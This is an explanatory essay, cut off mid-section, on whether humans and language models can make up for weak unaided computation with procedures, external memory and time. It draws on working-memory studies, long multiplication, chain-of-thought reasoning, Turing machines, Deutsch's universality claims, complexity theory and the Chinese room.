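# Can general reasoners make up for weak raw computation with procedures, paper and time?

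## The question and a worked example

Most adults cannot multiply 4,738 by 6,295 in their heads, but most can do it in a few minutes with a pencil, paper and the method they learned at primary school. A pocket calculator does the multiplication easily but can do little else. A person can do many other things, including making up for this kind of weakness by writing things down, following a procedure and working slowly.

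A general reasoner is a person or system that can work on many kinds of problems and can choose or devise a method for a new one. Humans are the familiar example, and large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the newer one. Both do badly on some tasks when they have to answer immediately. The question is whether procedures, time and external memory can produce reliable results where unaided processing fails, and what resources that takes. External memory is any store outside the reasoner's own processing that it can write to and read back, such as paper or a computer file.

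### Why the sum fails in the head

School multiplication breaks 4,738 × 6,295 into sixteen single-digit products, one for each pairing of a digit from the first number with a digit from the second. Most of these products leave a carry. Together they make four partial products, one for each digit of 6,295, which add up to the answer. Each step is easy, but keeping track of the results is hard. Someone doing this mentally who has reached the last partial product must remember 1,397,710 (the sum of the first three) while working out 28,428 from right to left, along with the current carry and which digit comes next.

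All this has to fit into working memory, which holds the few items a person can keep in mind and manipulate at once. The psychologist George Miller's famous 1956 figure for its capacity was seven items. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that Miller had meant this as a rough estimate and that the real limit averages about four chunks. A chunk is whatever a person has learned to treat as one unit, such as a familiar four-digit date. Cowan (2010), in *The Magical Mystery Four*, gave a limit of three to five meaningful items for young adults.

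Psychologists still dispute the limit on working memory. Juan Pascual-Leone, who defends a limit closer to seven, objected that Cowan had counted the items people remember but not the attention they spend on knowing what to do with them. Cowan replied that the tests behind the higher figure gave people time to group and rehearse. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compared a test from each camp and found the estimates one unit apart when the lower-scoring test showed its items only briefly. They explain the gap by suggesting that the operation itself takes up one unit in that test. If they are right, carrying out a procedure leaves less room for the digits in mental multiplication, whichever limit is correct.

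Each of the four chunks can contain several digits, and people can remember a telephone number by repeating it silently. But calculating competes with remembering for the same resources. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* (Hitch, Allen and Baddeley, 2024) reviews experiments in which people calculate while a second task occupies one part of working memory. The experiments show that mental arithmetic depends mainly on two parts, the store that silent repetition refreshes and the attention that directs the work, and that carrying a digit increases the load on both.

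Accuracy in mental multiplication falls quickly, well before problems reach four digits by four. *Memory Updating and Mental Arithmetic* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2016) analysed the answers of 47 people, most of them university students in Taiwan, who each did eighty mental multiplications with no time limit. They got 91.7% right when the problem was two digits by one, 86.1% for three by one, 72.7% for four by one and 59.6% for two by two. The weakest third got only 40.3% of the two-by-two problems right. By the researchers' count, the easiest problems take at least two steps and the hardest at least five. If every step carried the same risk of error, the score on the easiest problems would predict about 80% on the hardest. The actual score was some twenty points lower, which suggests that steps become less reliable as people have to keep more in mind, though the step count is too rough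 to prove it.

The same people took three memory tests. In one, they kept several digits in mind and changed them by small additions and subtractions, and their scores had a correlation of 0.615 with their multiplication scores. Remembering letters or the positions of dots predicted little. In a second experiment, with 53 people, a test of shifting remembered dots, with no numbers involved, also predicted success on the harder multiplications. The bottleneck therefore seems to be overwriting one item in memory without losing the rest, which is necessary for every carry.

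Training can move the limit a long way, so "cannot" here means "cannot without years of work". According to Guinness World Records' *‘Human Calculator Kid’ shatters six world records with incredibly speedy mental maths* (2025), 14-year-old Aaryan Shukla multiplied ten pairs of five-digit numbers mentally in 51.69 seconds, or about five seconds a pair. He had started at age six and was practising five or six hours a day.

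### The same sum on paper

To multiply 4,738 by 6,295 on paper, a person starts with the rightmost digits. Five times 8 is 40, so they write 0 and carry 4. Five times 3 is 15, and adding the 4 makes 19, so they write 9 and carry 1. Five times 7 is 35, and adding the 1 makes 36, so they write 6 and carry 3. Five times 4 is 20, and adding the 3 makes 23, so the first row is 23,690. The remaining digits of 6,295 stand for 90, 200 and 6,000, so the person puts one, two and three zeros at the right-hand end of their rows, then repeats the same steps with each digit.

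```
     4,738
×    6,295
----------
    23,690     4,738 × 5
   426,420     4,738 × 90
   947,600     4,738 × 200
28,428,000     4,738 × 6,000
----------
29,825,710
```

The calculation takes 43 small operations, counting each digit product, carry and column addition. None of these operations has a result above 72.

The procedure, a fixed sequence of steps that yields the result if each is done correctly, broke the problem into steps small enough for someone who knows the multiplication table. The paper held the intermediate results, so the person only had to keep in mind a couple of digits, a carry and their place in the procedure at any moment. Extra time made up for slow calculation. The paper also let the person go back and check the second row if they doubted it.

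The technology writer Howard Rheingold (1985) made a similar observation about adding two six-figure numbers. He thought almost nobody could do it in their head, but almost anyone over ten could do it in less than a minute with pencil and paper. He called the algorithm, or step-by-step recipe, the magic ingredient, which understates the role of the paper. The students in Taiwan had presumably learned the algorithm too, and without paper they still got four in ten of the two-digit problems wrong. Alan Turing's 1936 analysis of calculation started from a person who had both the algorithm and the paper.

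### How a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short runs of digits. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 such rounds. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) gives the standard formula for a text c of L tokens, in which the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on those before it:

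p(c[1:L]) = p(c[1]) × p(c[2] | c[1]) × … × p(c[L] | c[1:L−1])

Multiplication depends on how much computation can happen inside one round. Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a sequence of layers whose number is fixed when the model is designed. A longer text adds work to each layer, but that work runs in parallel and the number of layers stays the same. A hard question therefore gets the same depth of processing per token as an easy one. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that a transformer gains depth only when a token it has produced goes back in as input.

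Many steps in long multiplication must be done in order, because no column is final until the carry from the column to its right is known. A model that must answer at once has to produce the leading digits of 29,825,710 first, but the school method produces those digits last. If the model may write out the rows before the total, later rounds can read what earlier rounds wrote, so the text serves as paper.

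Experiments support this. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 result for a model with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The model got 5.2% of school maths problems right when trained to answer without intermediate steps, and 20.6% when trained with them. That model was small and is now very old, but size alone did not solve the problem. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a test made of chains of simple steps, each of which requires looking something up and combining it with what came before. Even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with 670 billion and about a trillion parameters, could not get past six steps in one turn when they answered directly. With written reasoning, models managed considerably more. The six-step limit is specific to that task and to the models of 2025.

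### Four conditions for a test

A test of a language model can allow it more or less help, and results from different conditions are easy to mix up.

| Condition | What the model may use | How it gets 4,738 × 6,295 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | The question alone | The product comes out with nothing written before it |
| Written reasoning | Its own intermediate text, produced before the answer | It writes the rows and carries, then the total |
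| External memory | Notes or files that last across repeated calls | One call saves a row, and a later call reads the rows and adds them |
| Tools | An outside program that does part of the work | It sends the two numbers to a calculator and copies the result |

Written reasoning is often called "chain of thought". A model that answers a question x immediately draws its answer y from P(y|x). A model that reasons in writing first draws the intermediate text z, then draws y given both x and z. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) writes this as P(y,z|x) = P(z|x)P(y|x,z). For multiplication, z can look much like the written working in a schoolchild's exercise book. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) splits the task for training into digit products, carries and similar pieces.

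The intermediate text has to fit into the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. External memory loosens that restriction because a file can hold results for later calls. An agent is a model that runs repeatedly in a loop, with memory or tools between calls, and its harness is the software that supplies the loop, the memory and the tools. A harness makes it harder to separate the model's contribution from that of the people who wrote the harness. If the harness determines which row the model computes next, for example, those people have supplied part of the procedure.

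Tools make that problem worse, because paper only stores what someone has worked out, while a calculator does the working out. When a model with a calculator gives a correct product, that is evidence that it can use a calculator but almost no evidence about whether it can multiply without one.

Some writers use "unaided" to mean answering at once, while others include written reasoning without files or tools. The same model can fail under one definition and succeed under the other. This difference reflects a disagreement about whether written reasoning is more like a model's thinking or more like its scratch paper. The human case doesn't settle the question, because mental arithmetic falls somewhere in between. The students in Taiwan wrote down no working, but they took as long as they liked and could go through the steps silently, one after another. From here on, unaided processing in a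 language model means answering at once, and any result that relied on written reasoning is described that way.

### What the question splits into

An argument about whether aids can make up for weak computation may be about any of four questions: whether the reasoner can reach the result at all, whether it can do so reliably, whether it can do so without using too much time or other resources, and whether it can find the method on its own.

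Anyone who can follow the rules of multiplication and has enough paper can work out 4,738 × 6,295. It is less obvious that procedures, paper and time are enough for tasks that nobody knows how to break into small steps.

Reliability depends on the per-step error rate, the chance that one step goes wrong. With 43 operations and an error rate of one in a hundred, about one attempt in three gives a wrong product, if the errors are independent and nobody corrects them. Similarly, *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* points out that errors can accumulate in a language model's long written reasoning until it no longer follows any workable plan. Some errors are also systematic, meaning they recur whenever the reasoner repeats the step. For example, a person who believes that 6 × 8 is 46 will get 29,823,710 on every try.

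The work grows with the size of the problem. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 single-digit multiplications, two eight-digit numbers take 64, and two hundred-digit numbers take 10,000. At five seconds each, those 10,000 would take a person about fourteen hours, not counting the addition. A language model that writes out its working uses tokens, which cost money and take time to generate.

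Nobody in the example had to find the method, because a school taught long multiplication. A reasoner that carries it out perfectly might never have invented it, or might not notice that a new problem calls for something similar.

One broad answer is that rules, paper and time are enough, because a reasoner that can reliably follow small steps and store its results outside itself can carry out any procedure. Weak unaided processing then makes it slower but doesn't limit which procedures it can carry out.

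The other is that limits remain. Errors can accumulate, and the time and paper needed can grow, until a result that is possible in principle is out of reach in practice. Some abilities also may not divide into steps that anyone could write down or that the reasoner would find without help.

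## The view that rules, paper and time are enough

The best argument for this view comes from Alan Turing's 1936 paper on the foundations of mathematics. Turing wanted to settle David Hilbert's question of whether a method could decide, for any mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, the main difficulty was to say exactly what counts as a "definite method". Turing could not show that every method fails until he knew what all methods have in common. Electronic computers did not exist yet, so he thought about a person calculating by rule in a child's squared exercise book.

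### A person calculating by rule

Turing broke the person's work into steps so small that it is hard to imagine dividing them further. The person uses a finite set of symbols, because with infinitely many, some would look too alike to tell apart. They can take in only a few symbols at a glance. Most people can read 4,738 in one look but have to read a fifty-digit number in pieces. Their next step depends on the symbols in front of them and on which of a finite number of states of mind they are in. A state of mind means whatever they are keeping track of, such as a carry. In a single step, the person writes or rubs out a symbol, looks at a nearby square, and perhaps enters a new state of mind.

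Adding the first two rows of the multiplication above, 23,690 and 426,420, fits this description. The person works from right to left and needs two states of mind, "carry" and "no carry". These are the six rules they use, in order:

| State of mind | Digits in the column | Digit to write | Next state of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 0 and 0 | 0 | No carry |
| No carry | 9 and 2 | 1 | Carry |
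| Carry | 6 and 4 | 1 | Carry |
| Carry | 3 and 6 | 0 | Carry |
| Carry | 2 and 2 | 5 | No carry |
| No carry | blank and 4 | 4 | No carry |

The written digits read 450,110 from the bottom up. A full table for addition needs about 200 rules, one for each combination of a state of mind and a pair of digits. The same rules will add two numbers with a million digits each. The person still has to remember only whether there is a carry, but the longer sum takes more paper and time.

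Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, replaced the person with an imaginary machine. It has a finite number of internal states and a tape, "the analogue of paper", divided into squares. It scans one square at a time. Its state and the scanned symbol determine whether it prints or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. Some of what it prints is the answer, and the rest is rough notes that it can erase later. Although it scans only one square at a time, it can add a column of two digits, because it can enter a different state for each possible first digit before it moves to the second.

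Turing justified the finite number of states by pointing out that human memory "is necessarily limited". Limited memory is therefore a premise of the argument, and the conclusion is that it doesn't restrict which procedures a person can carry out. Someone who can hold four items in mind rather than seven has to look at the paper more often.

The person doesn't even have to keep their state of mind in their head. In another version of the argument, reprinted in Infostory's *Alan Turing On Computable Numbers* (2013), Turing imagined someone who does one step at a time and then leaves the desk. Before leaving, they write a note that explains how to carry out the next step and write the next note. The progress of the work is then "completely determined by the note of instructions and the symbols on the tape". In the multiplication, a note might give the current row, the current digit and the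 carry. The person could come back a week later having forgotten everything, or a stranger could take over at each step, and the product would be the same.

### One table that can run any other

Each of these machines has a fixed table of rules and does one job, so a machine built for addition can't play chess. But Turing also described a universal machine, which can do the job of any other machine if someone first writes that machine's rules on its tape.

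To make this possible he needed a standard way of writing rules down. One of his examples is a machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever, with a blank square after each digit. It starts on a blank tape and has four rules:

| State | Scanned square | What the machine does | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blank | Prints 0, moves right | 2 |
| 2 | Blank | Moves right | 3 |
| 3 | Blank | Prints 1, moves right | 4 |
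| 4 | Blank | Moves right | 1 |

In Turing's code, a state is a D followed by As, and a symbol is a D followed by no Cs for a blank, one for 0 and two for 1. The first rule is that in state 1 (DA), on a blank (D), the machine prints 0 (DC), moves right (R) and enters state 2 (DAA). This is written as DADDCRDAA. Swapping each letter for a digit turns it into 313325311. All four rules, with a 7 to mark the end of each, make a single 47-digit number. A machine can therefore read a set of rules like any other string of symbols.

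The universal machine keeps a written record of the other machine's tape symbols, scanned square and state. To work out the next step, it finds the state and scanned symbol in the record, searches the other machine's list of rules for the one that begins with that pair, and writes a new record with that rule's changes made. Then it repeats the process. Its own rules cover only jobs such as finding, comparing and copying symbols, so they never have to change, whatever the other machine does.

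Jack Copeland, the editor of *The Essential Turing* (2004), traces the modern computer's stored program to this idea. He also points out that Turing's simple machines can compute anything that any computer on the market can. A commercial chip has more elaborate basic operations, such as adding two numbers in a single step, but these only reduce the number of steps needed.

People can find, compare and copy symbols too. The logician Alonzo Church, who reviewed Turing's paper in 1937, wrote that a human calculator with pencil, paper and explicit instructions is a kind of Turing machine. In "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing went further and wrote that a man who has paper, pencil and rubber, and who submits to strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine. This claim is stronger because the man can follow any set of instructions he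 is given, whereas Church's calculator follows only one. He doesn't need any talent for the subject or to know what the symbols mean.

### How much this establishes

The argument has two parts, and the first is more secure than the second. The first is that a person can carry out any table of rules, given enough paper and time. This is hard to deny, because a schoolchild could do each step. The second, known as the Church–Turing thesis, is that such tables cover everything any reasoner could do by a definite method. This can't be proved, because "definite method" was an informal idea before Turing and Church made it precise, and no proof can show that a precise definition matches an informal idea. The main evidence for the thesis is that Kurt Gödel, Church and Turing each gave a definition in very different terms, and all three cover exactly the same functions.

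If both parts are right, a faster reasoner with a larger memory will finish sooner than a person with a pencil, but it can't carry out any procedure that the person couldn't.

Some questions have no procedure that answers them. Turing proved that no machine can decide, for every possible machine, whether it will go on printing digits forever, and he used this to show that the method Hilbert had asked about does not exist. But this limit applies equally to the fastest computer and a person with a pencil, so more raw computing power does not help to overcome it.

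A person working by hand at one step a second, without sleeping, would need almost 32 years to do the billion simple steps that an ordinary processor does in about a second. The argument also assumes that the paper never runs out and that the person never makes a mistake. Turing's requirement of "strict discipline" is much harder to meet than it sounds, since few people could copy symbols for even a day without a slip.

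### Deutsch's argument about understanding

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of the theory of quantum computation, defends the much larger claim that people can come to understand anything that can be understood at all. He was answering several scientists who doubt this. The biologist Richard Dawkins has argued that the human brain evolved to deal with the narrow range of things that mattered to our ancestors, so we have no reason to expect it to cope with the rest of the universe. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

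Deutsch argues that if the brain is too slow or its memory too small, technology can make up the difference. He thinks people have been doing this for centuries with pencil and paper, and he quotes a remark he attributes to Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I." In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, he adds that if anyone builds a computer that thinks faster than the brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. He does allow for practical limits, since many versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, would take longer than the age of the universe to solve.

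The other possibility is that humans are limited by something other than speed or memory, so more of either would not help. For example, another species might understand concepts using special brain hardware that humans lack. Deutsch told Patel that such hardware could only be another computer. A part of the brain affects the rest by sending electrical signals and changing the levels of chemicals, so a person who lacked that part could instead use an artificial device that computed the same signals and changes. Deutsch gave a more general reason when Sam Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, asked why a superintelligent alien might not find us as hard to teach as a chicken. Explanations are a form of information, and physical objects have only one basic way of processing information, the kind of computation that Turing described. Hardware can therefore differ only in speed and memory,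 which Deutsch addressed in the first half of his argument.

The remaining claim is that part of the world is closed to human understanding, whatever equipment people have. Deutsch considers this equivalent to saying that the world is not explicable, and calls it "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". He argues that if our explanations stop at some boundary, no theory about what lies beyond it can be better than any other, including the theory that Zeus rules there. The boundary wouldn't protect the explanations on our side either, because what lies beyond it can affect what happens here. If something inexplicable could act on the planets, for example, Newton's account of their orbits would hold only while it didn't interfere, and nobody could explain why it didn't.

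He supports this by arguing that, with the right knowledge, people could bring about any physical change, such as turning air and water into trees, unless the laws of nature forbid it. If there were a change that no law forbade but that nobody could ever bring about, whatever they knew, that permanent failure would be a testable regularity in nature. Deutsch holds that every regularity has an explanation, and the explanation of this one would be a law of nature or a consequence of one. The laws would therefore have forbidden the change after all. For the same reason, he doesn't accept that an accident of human biology could be a permanent barrier. If progress turned out to require two thumbs on each hand, people could build robots or gloves that had them.

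Patel asked whether Deutsch had a principled reason to reject claims that certain problems are insoluble. Deutsch conceded that no experiment could prove his own view wrong, but he objected that a bare claim of impossibility is compatible with anything, including the theory that a robot had replaced Patel a minute earlier. In his view, anyone who says that something is impossible should explain why. Mathematicians have done so for undecidable propositions, which no procedure can settle. Even with such limits, he thinks, people could still understand a law of physics that contained a function nobody could compute. Physicists could write the function as f(x) and study its properties, although they would lose some ability to make predictions.

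The step that critics question most is the one from "humans can't explain it" to "it has no explanation".

### What Deutsch needs beyond Turing

Turing's argument is about carrying out rules that already exist, while Deutsch's is about creating explanations that nobody has yet thought of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the mind in Turing's 1936 paper as "only a mind following a rule". If Turing is right, a child who has never heard of long multiplication can do it from a good enough instruction sheet. Deutsch's argument implies that people without such a sheet could eventually work out what to write on one and why it works.

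This view is right only if creating explanations is a kind of computation, which a program could do. Deutsch believes that it is, and told Harris that a universal computer with the right program can perform any transformation of information, "including knowledge creation". Turing's 1936 analysis doesn't show that creating explanations is computation, because it covers only people who are deliberately following rules. Deutsch insists that nobody can derive explanations mechanically from observations, and that people instead guess and then criticise their guesses. This is consistent with his view, since a program could also guess and criticise. But someone who doubts that the mind is a program could accept everything Turing proved and still reject Deutsch's conclusion.

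The reasoner must also have the right program. A laptop with only a spreadsheet on it is as universal as any other computer, but it explains nothing. Deutsch guesses that a chimpanzee's brain is big enough to hold the knowledge it would need to create explanations, but that the chimpanzee could acquire that knowledge only through microscopic surgery. He also told Harris that for almost all of human existence people had the capacity for science but did not use it, because their culture was wrong. So by his own account, a reasoner can have enough speed, memory and time and still make no progress, and he doesn't claim that people with the right knowledge and culture are sure to succeed.

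Finally, a program that can create some explanations must be able, given enough time, to create all of them. Turing settled the equivalent question for procedures by writing out the universal machine's rules. Nobody has written out a program for creating explanations, let alone shown that it could create every explanation. Deutsch relies instead on his argument that the world must be explicable, which is much more open to dispute than a table of rules.

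He could try to close this gap with Turing's result. If an alien's thinking is a computation, a person could in principle carry it out by hand, one rule at a time, and end up with the alien's explanation on paper. But the person could do this without knowing what any of the symbols meant, so they might not understand the explanation any better than before.

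## The view that limits remain

People who doubt that rules, paper and time are enough raise three objections. The first is that the work would take too long. Carrying out another mind's thinking by hand would take a very long time, and language models let us calculate how long, because everything a model does to produce its next token is arithmetic that a person could do with a pencil. The second is that being able to follow any procedure doesn't supply the right one. The third is that a result reached this way may not really be the person's own.

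### Cost

To produce one token, a model multiplies each of its parameters by another number and adds the product to a running total, which makes about two operations per parameter. Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters and a person does one operation every ten seconds, without sleeping:

```
100 billion parameters × 2 operations    = 200 billion operations
200 billion operations × 10 seconds      = 2 trillion seconds
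2 trillion seconds ÷ 31.6 million a year ≈ 63,000 years
```

Ten seconds per operation is a low estimate, since most people take a few minutes to multiply two four-digit numbers. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, but a tenth of the work would still take 6,300 years per token. A 500-token answer from the full model would take about 32 million years. The parameters, written 500 to a sheet, would fill 200 million sheets, a pile about 20 kilometres high.

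Deutsch replies that people can use technology to speed up their own thinking, and this works well here. A billion people with pencils, doing 200 operations each, would need 33 minutes to compute one token even if they never had to wait for one another's results, while a computer takes a fraction of a second. But someone who uses the computer is no longer claiming that paper and time are enough.

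Faster equipment helps much less with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs arranged by size, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Before the largest disc can move, all the others must be on the spare peg, and afterwards they have to go back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, whatever the method. At one move a second, ten discs take 1,023 moves, or about 17 minutes. Sixty-four discs take about 18.4 quintillion moves, or about 585 billion years, more than forty times the age of the universe. A machine making a billion moves a second would finish in about 585 years, but with ten more discs it would need about 600,000 years.

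Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that philosophers are wrong to treat differences in the number of steps a problem takes as practical details. Complexity theorists study how that number grows with the size of the problem, n. School multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. This is polynomial growth, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The number of moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi grows exponentially with the number of disks. Aaronson compares the gap between polynomial and exponential growth to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

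He finds an early example in Kurt Gödel's 1956 letter to John von Neumann. Gödel asked about deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols, a narrower version of the Hilbert question that Turing had settled. A computer can do this by checking every string up to that length, but if n is 1,000, the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before the computer finished.

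Changing the machine almost never moves a problem across this line. Aaronson admits that the line is rough, since an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient even though nobody could use it. The hand-run language model also counts as efficient, because a person is slower than a computer by an enormous but fixed factor, and complexity theorists ignore fixed factors. The 63,000 years therefore come from the person's slowness, which better equipment can remove, while the 585 billion years come from the task and apply to everyone. Aaronson likewise says that, as far as anyone knows, the problems his field calls intractable are at least as hard for people as for computers. Exponential running time is therefore a poor reason to think that some stronger reasoner could get answers that humans never will.

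Deutsch told Patel that no computer would have enough time and memory to simulate the whole universe, but he distinguishes that kind of limit from a limit on what a machine can compute at all. He separated the two less cleanly in his 1997 book *The Fabric of Reality*, where he used "universality" to mean machines that "do not require impracticably large resources". By that standard an ordinary Turing machine isn't universal, because as far as anyone knows it would need exponentially more steps than the quantum computer it was imitating. A person with a pencil isn't universal either, although Deutsch could answer that people can build quantum computers.

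His better defence is that his claim is about explanations, which can be short enough for people to understand even when the computation is too long for them to carry out. Nobody will ever finish the 64-disc puzzle by hand, but a few sentences can explain why it takes so many moves.

### Finding the right procedure

Deutsch's critics think his comparison between computers and people is weakest where people have to come up with the program themselves. A reasoner that can follow any procedure could perhaps try them all, at least when it can recognise a correct answer, but this can take far too long. Even Turing's four-rule machine has a 47-digit description, and there are about 5 × 10³⁹ numbers of that length that use only the digits 1 to 7. Trying them all at a billion a second would take more than 10²³ years, and a useful program is usually much longer.

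Recognising an answer is often far easier than finding it. Aaronson uses the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's example that most people can check fairly quickly that 43 × 37 = 1,591, but few could name the prime factors of 1,591. The best-known open question in computer science, P versus NP, is whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, where "quick" means a polynomial number of steps. Aaronson writes that if the answer were yes, it would be as if anyone who could appreciate a great symphony could also compose one. Nearly all complexity theorists assume the answer is no, though nobody has proved it.

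Sometimes the right idea makes an apparently hopeless task trivial. Anyone can see that 1,001 pigeons won't fit into 1,000 holes with at most one pigeon in each. Aaronson reports that the standard puzzle-solving programs of the time, given this problem as a logical formula, tried one arrangement after another and would have taken an exponential number of steps. The computers running them were as universal as any other, and more memory or time would hardly have helped.

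Deutsch doesn't think people search blindly, but his critics reply that people's guesses may have a limited range. Brains may have built-in structure, such as the innate grammar that Noam Chomsky proposed, and nobody can wipe a brain and reload it like a computer. People also can't set out to correct a blind spot they don't know they have. Critics also object that a system can be universal in one domain and still lack something outside it. For example, a notation that can express every whole number may have no way to write one half.

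The critics also think that the ability to explain comes in degrees, whereas Deutsch thinks a mind either has all of it or none. Patel raised a version of this objection with Deutsch, saying that more than a fifth of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey and can't add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch answered that a difficulty this common can't be a hardware fault and must come from what people have learned and want to learn. He gave the example of a man who often says he would like to speak Mandarin, and whose brain doesn't prevent him from learning it, but who will never want it enough to do the work.

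Patel pointed out that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart have a correlation of about 0.8, which is hard to explain if the differences are learned. Deutsch suggested that the cause might be something the studies don't control for, such as adults treating children differently because of their appearance. He may be right, but he had no evidence for this, and it would not much help someone who needs a result this year.

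In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes thinking faster from thinking better. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, describes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds, and a billion people with pencils would be a crude attempt at one. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are at the things they can do. Bostrom compares the gap between it and humans to the gap between humans and other animals. He also mentions people who otherwise function normally but can't recognise a simple tune, which suggests that some abilities depend on special circuitry rather than general intelligence.

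This claim is about what is possible "in practice", so it does not necessarily contradict Deutsch. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that a person can carry out the steps of any Turing machine, though very slowly. He also thinks that each kind of superintelligence could eventually build the others. The reading group's summary distinguishes direct reach, the tasks a mind can do itself, from indirect reach, which includes whatever it can do through the things it builds. On Bostrom's view, the three kinds of superintelligence differ only in direct reach.

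The British AI researcher Wilks (2019) found it odd to conclude this about a mind that is merely very fast. The novelist Vernor Vinge had raised a similar doubt in 1993, when he asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. It presumably wouldn't, so speed is enough only for a mind that already has some ability to invent methods. Humans clearly have some of this ability, but Deutsch and his critics disagree about whether they have enough to reach every insight, and neither side has a proof.

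### Whose ability is it?

If people build a machine that produces an insight they couldn't have reached themselves, they get the result, but it is less clear that they did the thinking. Paper raises the same doubt on a smaller scale. Aaronson asks in a footnote why a study of the "unaided" human intellect should allow pencil and paper but not a computer.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in "The Extended Mind" (1998) that paper can be part of a person's thinking. One of their examples is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about a second to turn a shape 90 degrees in their heads, but only about a third of a second to turn it on the screen, including the time to choose the button. Good players therefore turn shapes on the screen to find out whether they will fit. Clark and Chalmers hold that a process that would count as thinking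 if it happened in the head should also count when part of it happens outside, as in long multiplication on paper.

Clark and Chalmers apply the same reasoning to memory. Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks the address up in a notebook he always carries and automatically trusts. They say Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

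Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, the best-known critics of Andy Clark's view that tools can be part of the mind, object that using a thing while thinking does not make it part of the thinking. They joke that Clark would have to say a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Clark answered that nobody expects a single neuron to think either. Robert Rupert points out that human memory has quirks that notebooks lack. For example, remembering an old telephone number can interfere with learning a new one. He therefore thinks psychologists should treat a notebook as something a mind uses rather than as part of the mind.

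Someone who only wants to know 4,738 × 6,295 doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the product is the same whether a person multiplied with the help of paper or the person and the paper multiplied together. The dispute matters only for deciding whether the ability belongs to the person or to the person and the paper together.

In John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from a 1980 paper, the output is right but the person producing it understands none of it. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which to him are meaningless shapes. He follows the rules, copies out other shapes and passes them back, and the people outside find his answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Many critics replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system,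 including the rulebook and the paper, much as Clark and Chalmers later said about Otto and his notebook. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do everything in his head and still not understand a word of Chinese.

Some critics object to Searle's Chinese room because of the resources it would need. Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, repeat Ian Parberry's objection that there is no possible world in which computation uses no resources. If the rulebook lists every possible conversation, it grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, and the man could never find the right page in time. Aaronson notes that such a list would be finite but too big for the observable universe. A program compact enough to fit in a room would need something like concepts and an ability to reason. Some of Searle's critics think such a program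 would understand, though Aaronson doesn't take a side.

When Searle described the Chinese room, its rulebook was imaginary. Language models now converse well in Chinese, and their parameters fit on a few disks, so a modern version of the man in the room is a person running a model by hand. He would take 63,000 years to produce each token, which is far too slow to pass for a native speaker. But Searle's argument doesn't depend on speed, because a faster man with the same rules would understand no more Chinese. The example also shows that carrying out every step oneself is not enough to make an ability one's own, since the man does all the arithmetic but the skill in Chinese came from the training that set the parameters.

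Searle's objection therefore doesn't dispute that the results are correct, whereas lacking a method, or needing too much time or paper, can prevent a person from getting any result. Understanding still makes results somewhat more reliable, because it helps people notice mistakes. Someone who knows what multiplication means can see that 4,738 × 6,295 must be near 5,000 × 6,000, or 30 million, and will be suspicious of an answer of 2,982,571. The man in the room would follow a misprinted rule as carefully as a correct one. The rulebook could include checks, but they would catch only the kinds of error that its author had thought of.

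## What has been proved about language models with notes and memory

Turing's argument relies on someone who can follow a table of rules with pencil and paper. Whether a language model could do this is partly a mathematical question, because a transformer is defined precisely enough for theorists to prove what it could or couldn't compute. The answer depends heavily on which aids the model has.

### Answering at once

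When a transformer answers immediately, its fixed number of layers limits how many dependent steps it can carry out in a row, because a step that needs another's result must happen in a later layer.

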